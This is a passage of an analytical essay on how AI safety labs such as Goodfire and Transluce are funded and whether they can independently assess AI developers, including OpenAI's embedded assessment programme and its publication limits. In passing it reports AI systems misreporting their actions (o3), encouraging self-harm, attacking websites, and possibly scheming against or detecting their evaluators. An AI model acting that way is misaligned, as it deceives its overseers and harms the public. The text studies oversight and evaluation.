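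Transluce had no investors to please and reached a related conclusion earlier, so the basic finding probably doesn't depend on Goodfire's need for capital. The optimism about what the finding means might depend on it. Goodfire's researchers wrote the study and judged the evidence themselves, and they would benefit if others believed them. University researchers also benefit from exciting results, but they rarely own shares that gain value from those results.

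Here the company pursued ambitious research while a richer laboratory turned to quicker, more practical work, the opposite of what commercial pressure is often expected to produce. Seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Lindsey's reason was that a complete explanation had proved difficult. Venture investors may encourage ambition because they need a huge success, which a modest improvement in debugging will not produce. That can fund research that others have given up on, but it also rewards a company for sounding more confident than its results justify.

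### What Goodfire lets others check

Goodfire ran these experiments on open models, which makes its claims much easier to check than anything a developer reports about a private model. It also published a browsable copy of the retrained InceptionV1 and an atlas of Qwen neurons. The links at the top of the November study lead to the atlas, a PDF and a plain-text version, but not to code or the text used in the tests. inneratom-ai could still test the pruning result, because the rule is simple. It plans to try repeating the 90% estimate, which is harder because it requires deciding what counts as one job. Similar findings on Kimi K3 will be harder still to check, because few outsiders can afford to run experiments on a model that size.

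Before this, Goodfire had released its sparse autoencoders for two Llama models and the details of its parameter decomposition method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests an Anthropic method on a case where researchers already know the answer, which is useful but brings little recognition. Goodfire has also published practical guides to using research agents and to collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. It has also reported some unflattering results, such as the small model that matched its Rakuten filter and the fish stories it couldn't remove.

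Goodfire withholds some of its training methods, its customers' data and most of its commercial results. Safety and privacy explain part of this, but its choice of what to publish also suits the business. Papers about how models work attract researchers and customers, while Goodfire might sell a method for training better models. Outsiders cannot tell how many failed experiments it has left unpublished, though the same is true of most university laboratories.

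## How does Transluce pay for its work, and has that changed its research?

Unlike Goodfire, Transluce relies on donors rather than investors. In 2025, personal donations from Anthropic and OpenAI employees made up 38% of its revenue, and payments from customers made up roughly a fifth. Since 2024, its publications have shifted from models' internals towards their behavior. Donors probably had little influence on this shift, because the founders had planned much of it from the start and outsiders can rarely examine the internals of the leading models.

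### An $11 million target

Around the end of 2025, Transluce appealed for money on Manifund, a website through which donors fund charitable projects. It wanted $11 million for the year, $2 million of it through Manifund. Goodfire's last funding round would cover that target for more than thirteen years. Transluce planned to divide the money roughly like this:

| Purpose | Share | Amount at the full target |
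|---|---|---|
| Existing research: more engineers, ten times the computing budget, an infrastructure team | 60% | $6.6 million |
| Testing new models, and risks of acute public concern such as manipulation, mental health and child safety | 15% | $1.65 million |
| Governance: standards, support for other evaluators, advice to governments | 10% | $1.1 million |
| New research, on unexpected effects of fine-tuning and failures involving several AI systems | 10% | $1.1 million |
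| Office, legal and other overhead | 5% | $0.55 million |

Earned revenue made up about 20% of Transluce's funding at the time. Transluce hoped to turn this into "a sustainable business" and to use donations to keep operating until then.

It is unclear how much money Transluce received. American charities have to make their tax returns public, and Transluce would file under its registered name, Clarity AI Research Inc. A full return would show total income, spending and the highest salaries, but charities can withhold donors' names from the public copy. With extensions, the return for 2025 was not due until the middle of November 2026. For now, the best figures are the percentages Transluce has disclosed.

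Named grants are hard to find too. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* covers $34.3 million of recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It lists $919,000 for FAR.AI, $548,000 for the evaluator METR and $276,000 for Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. Transluce is not on the list, though the list is incomplete. The largest recommendation on it was about $2 million, so even a grant that size would have left Transluce far short of its target. Much of the money also depended on other donors. For example, Tallinn would pay $719,000 of FAR.AI's grant only to match other gifts.

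Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, lists both Transluce and Goodfire in the portfolio of Halcyon, which backs new AI safety organisations. The directory is a secondhand source and gives no amounts. If it is right, Halcyon must support the two in different ways, since Transluce is a charity and has no shares to sell.

### Gifts from developers' employees

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, has the clearest information about its donors. In 2025, 32% of Transluce's revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce could spend all of these gifts however it liked. Neither company donated to Transluce or bought anything from it.

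If customers supplied 20% of revenue over the same year, about 42% came from everyone else, presumably foundations and other individuals. It is also unclear whether the Anthropic money came from one rich employee or from fifty. A single donor is more likely to change their mind than fifty are to do so all at once.

The 38% may understate how much of the money is tied to AI developers, because Transluce counts only donors who worked at a developer when they gave. The figure would exclude someone who left Anthropic in 2024 with a fortune in its shares and donated in 2025.

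Transluce refuses money that would give a funder control over its publications or put a subject off limits. It may accept money from AI developers, including payment for evaluations, but each year it has to publish the share of its revenue that comes from developers and their employees. It also has to disclose when someone has paid for an evaluation and when its research has used free computing credits. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers, and staff with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, can't evaluate that developer's models.

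FAR.AI's policy is stricter in one way, because it caps income from for-profit developers at 10%. Transluce has no cap and could take half its revenue from developers as long as it published the figure. Transluce designed its policy to meet a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network it founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*, so it helped set the standard it meets. But the 32% from one developer's employees is awkward for an independent evaluator to publish, and a policy written only for show would not have required Transluce to disclose it. Disclosure won't satisfy critics who think evaluators should take no money from people with a stake in the companies they evaluate.

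### How Docent works

Transluce's main product, Docent, helps people find out what AI agents did. An agent's transcript records its messages, the tools it used and the results it got back. Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts* points out that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A developer may have thousands of transcripts, too many for anyone to read, and an overall score doesn't show why the agent failed.

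Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes how a user might investigate 100 of these transcripts:

1. A database query selects the transcripts, for example all the runs in which the agent failed.
2. A language model reads each transcript separately and answers the same question about it, such as what mistakes the agent made. This takes 100 separate calls to the model.
3. Another query collects the 100 answers.
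4. A language model reads all the answers together and sorts them into five to ten groups.

In Transluce's example, a small, cheap model does the 100 readings and a larger one does the sorting. The user can then repeat the process within the largest groups until they find a problem specific enough to fix.

The user normally asks a coding agent, such as Claude Code, to write this plan. Coding agents can misread data or pick out examples that suit a story, and these mistakes don't show in the finished report. Transluce therefore added a display where users can inspect every step and, if they choose, approve each round of reading before it runs (*Introducing Analysis Plans*, 2026). The reports also link each claim to the runs behind it, according to Transluce's *Docent Agent*. These features don't make the language model's judgement reliable. Transluce warns that a model asked to compare two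 transcripts will probably find a difference whether or not there is one, so users should treat such comparisons as sources of hypotheses.

Vague questions also cause trouble. People disagree about what counts as sycophancy, so two readers could judge the same transcript differently. According to *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Docent can turn an intuitive description of such a behaviour into detailed rules for recognising it. Someone who disagrees with the result can then at least point to the rule they would change.

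In *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), Transluce used Docent to find out why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on a test of complex command-line tasks. The official gap was 6.5 percentage points, and it was 11.4 when Transluce reran the test. In under an hour of using Docent, Transluce found that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one. The newer model often started slow jobs, such as training a model or installing large packages, and the instructions didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model was ahead by 7 points. That comparison may favor the newer model, because it leaves out the tasks on which that model was slowest. Still, a developer would fix a failure to account for a time limit quite differently from an inability to do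 the tasks.

Like Apollo's Watcher, Docent isn't interpretability in the strict sense, because it analyses what agents write and do without looking at their activations.

### Who uses it and who pays

By the time of the Manifund appeal, more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the evaluators METR and Apollo, the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, government evaluators and university groups. Anthropic used it in analysing the safety of Claude 4 before release.

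Anyone can try the hosted version of Docent, which was still in public alpha, an early test stage, in June 2026. Transluce also publishes code for Docent and several of its research tools. It sells help with running Docent inside a company's own cloud, for customers who can't send their transcripts elsewhere. In *Self-hosting*, Transluce asks these customers to get in touch and mentions features such as Microsoft sign-in and audit records. Large organisations typically require such features, which research alone would not call for.

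Some of the earned revenue likely came from the EU AI Office, which Transluce works for as a contractor. Transluce presumably supplies it with advice or technical methods, since it had carried out no paid evaluations for anyone by November 2026. The rest probably came from companies that use Docent and from work for insurers or other businesses. Bridgewater uses Docent, so it is an obvious candidate, but it may not pay. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also used Docent, but Transluce received no money from AI developers as organisations in 2025.

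If Transluce's total income were $11 million, 20% would be $2.2 million. One government contract and a few large companies could supply that much, but with so few customers, losing one contract could remove a large part of that revenue.

Docent also competes with free tools. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers an open-source tool for analyzing transcripts to find out why agents succeed or fail, described in *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. In October 2026 it released a second tool, built on the first. AISI's *Transect* (2026) presents it as a way to turn a long transcript into an interactive report and check a language model's interpretation against the original text. Government evaluators are among Docent's users, and they may now prefer a tool that a government maintains. Transluce could still sell convenience and support, as Goodfire did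 with Ember.

### From neurons to rogue agents

Transluce released its first tools on the day it launched in October 2024. One produced written descriptions of what individual neurons respond to. Another, Monitor, let people see which neurons were active during a conversation and change them.

In the comments on Transluce's founding letter on LessWrong, a user described asking Llama how many r's are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. Monitor showed active neurons connected with currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" can stand for rupees. When the user suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. This is a good example of what interpretability can offer, since few people would have guessed that rupees were involved. But one success doesn't prove that those neurons caused the error, because suppressing other neurons might also have changed the answer.

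Transluce now sorts its work into three main categories:

| | 2024, from October | 2025 | 2026, to 6 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models for oversight | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Evaluations | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Incident investigations | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| News and essays | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In 2025, Transluce evaluated models by training AI agents to write realistic prompts that would bring out rare behaviours in them. An agent that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from, so Transluce guided the search by estimating a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, the model would show the behaviour. *3b1b Talent*, a recruiting page from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, reports that the agents found open models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts. That year Transluce also tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that it often claimed to have taken actions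 it had not.

The incident investigations began in September 2026, when Transluce reported signs of AI agents trying to hack websites and using aggressive techniques to get public data from American and Canadian government sites. Three of the five investigations are volunteers' blog posts. In one, agents apparently answered a difficult test question about a jazz recording by spreading code across dozens of web addresses.

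Transluce's interpretability research has shifted into training models for oversight. The lab aims to build AI models that are better than any person at testing other models and answering questions about their behaviour. It now includes the 2024 neuron descriptions and Monitor in this category, which makes its research look more continuous than it may have seemed at the time.

Judging mostly by titles, four of Transluce's seven research pieces from 2025 are about models' internals, compared with only one clear case among the 16 from 2026. This comparison overstates the decline, because Transluce's interpretability work has always come in bursts. All four pieces appeared within about five weeks at the end of 2025, after a year in which it had listed none. Some of the other work on oversight models may also use activations.

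Transluce's continuing interpretability work is more ambitious than its early tools. In December 2025, it introduced Predictive Concept Decoders, assistants that translate a model's activations into a short list of concepts and then use the list to answer questions about what the model will do. The decoders became more accurate and easier to understand with more training. They could also reveal hints or jailbreaks missing from the model's own reports, though researchers had planted some of them. In April 2026, Transluce updated its code for tracing circuits of neurons. That August, it reported on scaling activation oracles to models with trillions of parameters. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

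### What best explains the change

Most of the change follows the founders' original plan. On launch day they released a tool for bringing out unexpected behaviours alongside the two neuron tools. In their letter, they promised to extend the methods to training data and to interactions between several agents, and to work with AI developers and governments once outside experts had examined the tools. They also gave an example of how the parts might work together: a user could search for cases where features related to deception were active inside the model but absent from its output.

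The founders also thought that simple methods using more computing power would outperform hand-crafted ones, as had happened elsewhere in AI. This made them likely to move away from describing neurons one by one. A model trained to answer questions about activations fits their view much better than a person browsing neurons in Monitor. The results seem to have encouraged them, since Transluce's early tools worked well enough to build on, unlike Conjecture's early methods.

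Limited access probably explains much of the growth in evaluations. A reader of the 2024 letter asked how the tools could work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since outsiders don't have those models' parameters. Monitor mostly can't work on such models. Holding the leading developers to account requires studying the models people actually use, and outsiders have to do that by studying behaviour. Even Transluce's six-week pilot inside OpenAI concerns the company's alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

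Customers seem to have influenced Docent more than they have influenced Transluce's research. Some of Docent's features suit large companies, but the incident investigations and activation oracles don't look like attempts to sell it.

The main evidence that donors influenced Transluce's research is that its later work matched its appeal. Transluce told donors it would work on mental health and on unexpected effects of fine-tuning, and it published a mental health evaluation in August 2026 and two pieces on training effects in November. It may have chosen these topics because donors wanted them, or it may simply have carried out its own plans. The incident investigations are evidence against strong donor control, because Transluce was free to start them even though the appeal didn't mention them.

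Donors also showed little sign of wanting less interpretability. Neel Nanda, who urged others to give, posted four reasons for his enthusiasm under the fundraising appeal, and two were interpretability results. Transluce published its work on Predictive Concept Decoders the day after it announced its end-of-year fundraiser. If the timing was deliberate, Transluce must have thought interpretability would attract donors.

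### What donors can distort

Donors may still push a lab towards studying harms that people already worry about. It is easier for a donor to see why a chatbot shouldn't encourage self-harm than why a better way of tracing neurons is worth funding. Publicity strengthens this incentive. In its appeal, Transluce listed news coverage of its o3 findings and said that its report had been seen more often on social media than OpenAI's own announcement. A careful study that found nothing alarming would be much harder to use in this way. However, Transluce planned to spend only a quarter as much on new models and topical risks as on existing research, and a method that can find prompts that lead a chatbot to encourage self-harm could also be used to search for deception.

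Short-term funding is a more ordinary problem. Transluce asked for one year's funding to pay for engineers and infrastructure it would need for much longer. It also competes with AI developers for staff, and good researchers may hesitate to join an organisation that can't promise next year's salary. Conjecture and Apollo both found that raising money took up a lot of their leaders' time. Transluce says donations let it make longer-term bets, but large gifts spread over several years are more likely to do that than a new appeal each December.

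Transluce's income is also tied to AI developers' share prices, which is more unusual. It receives gifts from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, who often hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares. If both companies' shares lost half their value and these gifts fell by the same proportion, Transluce would lose 19% of its income, about as much as it earns from customers. Its rule against holding developers' shares protects its own savings from a crash, but not its donors'.

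This arrangement helps when AI companies are growing quickly, because donors then have more to give and there are more powerful models to examine. But the money could disappear when the public most needs an independent investigation. A serious AI accident might lower the developers' share prices and cut Transluce's income in the same month. Earned revenue could make up some of the loss, but only if the customers were outside the AI industry, or at least not short of money for the same reason.

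### What customers won't buy

The incident investigations support Transluce's argument that donations let it serve the public "even when commercial incentives diverge". No customer had an obvious reason to pay Transluce to find out that AI agents have been targeting government websites and tell everyone, though the agencies may be glad to know. Nor did any customer have an obvious reason to pay it to publish a catalogue of strange AI behaviours, or to give away tools that other evaluators would otherwise have to buy from it.

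Docent's customers often want to make their agents work better. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* suggests using it to improve an agent's instructions, compare versions of a model during training, and build better tests. The tests can reveal cheating, which is useful for safety. But finding out why an agent fails at its tasks, as the Terminal-Bench investigation did, mainly helps a developer make a more capable agent. If earned revenue grew from 20% of Transluce's funding to 80%, the staff who understand agents best would be under strong pressure to do this kind of work. Hobbhahn's worry about getting pulled sideways therefore applies to Transluce too, even though it is a charity.

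Transluce seems to understand this risk. In its appeal, it said its most likely failure was moderate success, such as building tools that people use but that don't fundamentally change how anyone understands AI. Docent could fail in that way even if it made enough money to support the whole organisation.

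## Can a lab assess the AI developers that fund it, hire it or might buy it?

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, in which staff from Goodfire, Transluce, Apollo Research and the nonprofit evaluator METR would work inside the company. OpenAI calls all four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but their terms differ widely. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and will publish a report, with some serious restrictions. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. A company in Goodfire's position can probably find real problems in a developer's models and help fix them, but outsiders can't conclude much from a lack of public criticism.

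### Why assessors want to be inside

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then said it would let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

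Until then, outsiders had mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and questioning a finished model doesn't reveal those procedures. The model may also recognise that someone is testing it.

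Outsiders can't get this kind of access without the developer's agreement. In 2025, METR listed three evaluations with no company involvement, all of models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. It evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies.

OpenAI has also published its view of what assessors should do. It wants them to examine its safety claims, which are specific statements that evidence can test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One example from Apollo's assessment is the claim that training did not give a model an incentive to subvert its developers. Such claims make up a safety case, and assessors are supposed to check whether the evidence holds up and whether OpenAI's staff followed the conditions the case depends on.

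OpenAI's principles would also give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers often accept delays like this, because announcing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. There is much less reason to delay publishing a finding that a company broke its own safety rules.

### Four sets of terms

Transluce and Apollo have described their own agreements with OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

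| | Goodfire | Transluce | Apollo | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Type of organisation** | Venture-funded company | Charity | Venture-funded company | Charity |
| **Task** | Monitor and debug training runs, and help with alignment | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Find out whether models subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
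| **Length** | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Four months | Unclear |
| **Access** | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, some staff | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
| **Payment** | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy on risk assessments |
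| **Main audience** | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI and the public | The public, through two reports | Unclear |
| **Publication** | Will publish "learnings and findings" as work progresses | Controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Will publish methods, conclusions and limitations | Unclear |
| **Redaction** | Unclear | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear |

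*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out METR's general policy and reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access and tokens. METR has some independence within its assignment. OpenAI selects the training run, and METR decides what to look for and which experiments to try. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

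Like Goodfire, Apollo has venture investors and a product to sell, but its agreement looks more like Transluce's. Apollo can publish two reports and explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Legal form therefore doesn't explain the differences in the table, and the most important difference between Goodfire and Transluce in this programme is who will use the findings. Investors may have influenced which assignment Goodfire wanted, but having investors didn't prevent Apollo from agreeing to report to the public.

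These terms seem better than earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it was under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this, but readers still couldn't tell what the original draft had contained. Under the new agreement, Transluce has editorial control and will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

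The restriction on internal-only models is harder to defend. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch 90% of deceptive answers from a released model, but only 50% from a model that OpenAI uses internally. Transluce could publish only the 90% figure. The full results would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public, even though a main reason for embedding assessors is that some of the worst risks arise before release. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep competitors from learning about unreleased models, but it could protect most of that information and still let Transluce publish a general finding, such as that OpenAI's tests worked much less well on a newer model.

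### What an unpaid assessor can still lose

Critics of the programme have mostly objected to how little access it gives assessors. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx wants assessors to interview employees because "they tell you what you're missing."

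Apollo's rules give OpenAI considerable control over these conversations. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation, such as a claim by an engineer that a monitor had been switched off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from a record. Apollo can, however, say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

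OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce also describes its pilot as a first step, but says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the four organisations are credible, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since an employee who couldn't use the company's messaging system or talk freely to colleagues would struggle in most jobs.

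By early December, Apollo was arguing with OpenAI in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, accused OpenAI of interpreting the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He also said OpenAI was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" during the discussions. Nightingale sided with Apollo, writing in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims.

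It is hard to know whether Apollo or OpenAI is right without seeing the contract. OpenAI's announcement promised selected "models and training checkpoints", and the plurals favour Apollo. But the promise was for the first stage of the work, and it let OpenAI choose what to share. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo therefore probably didn't expect generous access.

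This dispute shows that a venture-funded company may criticise a developer publicly while it is still working there. Apollo has something to gain, since a reputation for toughness is valuable to anyone who sells safety assessments. The dispute also shows that a developer can put pressure on an assessor without paying it anything, because OpenAI controls what Apollo sees and Apollo can't finish its assessment without OpenAI's cooperation.

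Transluce may face a subtler form of the same pressure. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, so Transluce will probably be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the next assessment. Without being dishonest, it might choose the gentler of two fair descriptions of a problem in that report, because more access next year would let it find more problems.

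### Assessor or contractor?

OpenAI describes Goodfire's main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire will embed researchers and use its own platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's researchers will then use the results to make the models safer. Mowshowitz writes that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability.

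Mowshowitz is right about the kind of work, whether or not OpenAI pays for it. Transluce's task is to judge whether OpenAI's tests are any good, and OpenAI may not like the answer. Goodfire's task is to help OpenAI understand and improve its models, so finding a serious problem would count as success for both companies. That makes it easier for Goodfire to be honest with OpenAI, but it doesn't give outsiders much assurance, because Goodfire could do its job well without telling them anything.

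There is still a strong case for the arrangement. Unlike Ai2, leading developers don't publish their training materials, so Goodfire has to work inside one of them to learn whether its methods work on the most important models. OpenAI's researchers can also act on a finding immediately, whereas a public report might take months to change anything. Someone who cares mainly about making the next model safer could reasonably prefer Goodfire's assignment to Transluce's.

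It would be a problem if OpenAI later presented Goodfire's work as independent evidence that a model was safe, because Goodfire would be checking a model it had helped to fix. For much the same reason, American law bars an accounting firm from keeping the books of a listed company it audits. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less reliable, so a clean result from the tools that guided the repairs would be weaker evidence than one from tools that were not used in them.

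Apollo Research has a milder version of this problem. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work in which Apollo stress-tested training that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming. Apollo has also been helping OpenAI repair its system for monitoring coding agents. It will now judge whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it if they did. Working with OpenAI should make Apollo better at judging this, but may also make it harder for Apollo to see faults in safeguards it helped improve.

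### Goodfire's conflicts of interest

OpenAI could be worth far more to Goodfire as a buyer than as a client. At the reported price of more than $5 billion, a sale to OpenAI would have been worth at least 2,500 times as much as a $2 million project. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. If so, Goodfire's founders are not simply trying to please OpenAI. But they could change their minds, and their investors would benefit if OpenAI or another rich developer made a higher offer.

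This gives Goodfire a reason to be more candid with a possible buyer than with the public. OpenAI would be unlikely to pay billions for a company that missed obvious problems, so Goodfire can best impress a possible buyer by finding serious ones. It gains nothing similar from publishing them. The conflict of interest is therefore more likely to affect what Goodfire publishes than how carefully it looks for problems, which is another reason to give little weight to a reassuring public statement.

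Anthropic's stake in Goodfire creates the opposite suspicion, that Goodfire might treat OpenAI harshly to help a competitor. Anthropic reportedly paid $1 million for the stake, which is probably too small to matter much to a company of its size. OpenAI may care more about confidentiality. It is letting a company partly owned by its main rival examine the internals of its models, so it presumably has contractual protection against leaks.

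Both developers also supply the models behind Silico, which gives Goodfire another reason to stay on good terms with them. Other AI developers are potential customers. A developer considering giving Goodfire access to its training runs would want to know how Goodfire had treated OpenAI, and a damaging public report might put it off. There are only a few leading developers, so Goodfire can't easily replace one it offends.

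Goodfire named Anthropic among its investors when it announced its Series A, and it has announced its work with OpenAI. For a public assessment to be convincing, readers would also need to know the size of Anthropic's stake, whether OpenAI was paying, and whether the two companies were still discussing a purchase. Any company would find it awkward to reveal purchase talks during negotiations, but this is the most important of the three facts, because readers would probably interpret a favourable assessment very differently if they knew that its subject was about to buy the assessor.

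### Which rules would bind a company?

Transluce helped to set AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum standard titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce, the standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest. A company could do this as easily as a charity, but the requirement does not itself limit conflicts, so its effect on Goodfire would depend on what Goodfire's policy said. Transluce plans to document its operating conditions at OpenAI against AEF-1, which should make its report easier to compare with others that use the standard.

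FAR.AI's policy is much stricter about money. As *We are committed to transparency* explains, its 10% cap covers revenue from for-profit AI developers and also from charities acting on their behalf. If $D$ is revenue from developers and $O$ is revenue from everyone else, then

$$\frac{D}{D+O} \le 0.1, \quad\text{so}\quad O \ge 9D$$

Under this rule, Goodfire would need $18 million from other customers before it could accept a $2 million project from OpenAI. If it reached the $390 million in annual revenue that its investors may need, it could take no more than $39 million of that from AI developers. The cap would restrict Goodfire even more if it covered every company that trains models, because Goodfire designed Silico for those companies.

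But the 10% cap would not cover Goodfire's biggest conflict. Anthropic's investment is not revenue, and if OpenAI bought Goodfire, the money would go to Goodfire's shareholders. A company could comply with the cap by earning nothing from AI developers and still hope that one of them would buy it for billions. FAR.AI doesn't need a rule about this, because a charity has no shareholders who could profit from its sale.

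Transluce's rules would also need changes to fit a company. Its recusal rule would apply to a Goodfire researcher who owned OpenAI shares, but not to one who owned only Goodfire shares, even if their value depended heavily on OpenAI's next offer. A rule that covered both would exclude most of Goodfire's staff, assuming they own shares or options, as startup employees usually do.

Transluce must also disclose, along with its results, any funding from the developer it evaluated, that developer's immediate competitors, or their employees. This matters in the OpenAI pilot because donations from Anthropic employees made up almost a third of Transluce's revenue in 2025. Goodfire could easily follow a similar rule, but the definition of funding would need to include purchases of shares. Transluce's definition covers only donations and revenue, so Goodfire wouldn't have to disclose Anthropic's investment.

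FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where it can, because free work would use charitable money to subsidise them. Transluce takes no payment, so its donors are effectively paying for staff who will help one of the world's richest startups improve its safety tests. That is a good use of donations if the public learns something it would not otherwise have learned, which makes the restrictions on publication a more serious problem. FAR.AI also signs non-disclosure agreements and often can't comment on models it tests before release, but it won't sign anything that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models.

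OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally stops people from moving between two organisations too soon, for example by taking a job at a company they have just assessed. These terms could bind Goodfire more effectively than another organisation's voluntary policy, because they would be part of its agreement with OpenAI. But to address Goodfire's main conflict, they would have to cover a purchase of the whole company, and OpenAI would have to enforce them even when it wanted to buy Goodfire itself.

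A developer could promise not to acquire an assessor, or hire the staff who did the assessment, for two years after the assessor publishes its conclusions. The assessor's investors would dislike losing a rich buyer for that time, but they often wait much longer than two years for a return. If Goodfire wanted to act as an independent assessor, this promise would be less of a burden than a cap like FAR.AI's and would address a larger conflict. If Goodfire only wanted to help OpenAI fix its models, the two could call the work consulting and wouldn't need the promise.

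### Whether charities are independent either

So far, the nonprofits look better placed than Goodfire to report on OpenAI. But Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that their independence is also doubtful. The AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve members, has called for AI companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman, who has been mapping the connections between these groups, repeatedly finds that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three.

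One example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then worked for a research centre and a grantmaker connected with effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding. The evaluators are also connected to one another. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce. None of this is improper, but Bak-Coleman argues that charitable status doesn't remove the links between an evaluator and the industry it evaluates.

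Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own policy on conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published every detail of its staff's conflicts. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, the funder was a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", and the evaluator was an organisation called "Cleaner Futures". Most would probably be suspicious. He expects supporters to reply that the billionaires have put their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs, but he thinks individual good intentions don't solve a structural problem. He is also concerned with whether the public will see the evaluators as legitimate, regardless of whether their findings are correct.

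Medical research provides some evidence that funding structure matters. The 2017 version of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman links to, compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. So if 50 out of 100 studies with other funding reached favourable overall conclusions, about 67 out of 100 industry-funded ones would.

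The industry-funded studies did about as well as the others on the usual measures of quality, so the reviewers could not explain the gap by poor quality. Part of the reason may be that sponsors influence which questions researchers study. A company can run a trial impeccably and still get a flattering result by comparing its new drug with a weak dose of an old one. OpenAI has a similar opportunity when it chooses which training run METR examines or which part of a model's training Apollo may see. An assessor could do excellent work on the material it received and still miss the most serious problem if that problem lay in something it was not shown.

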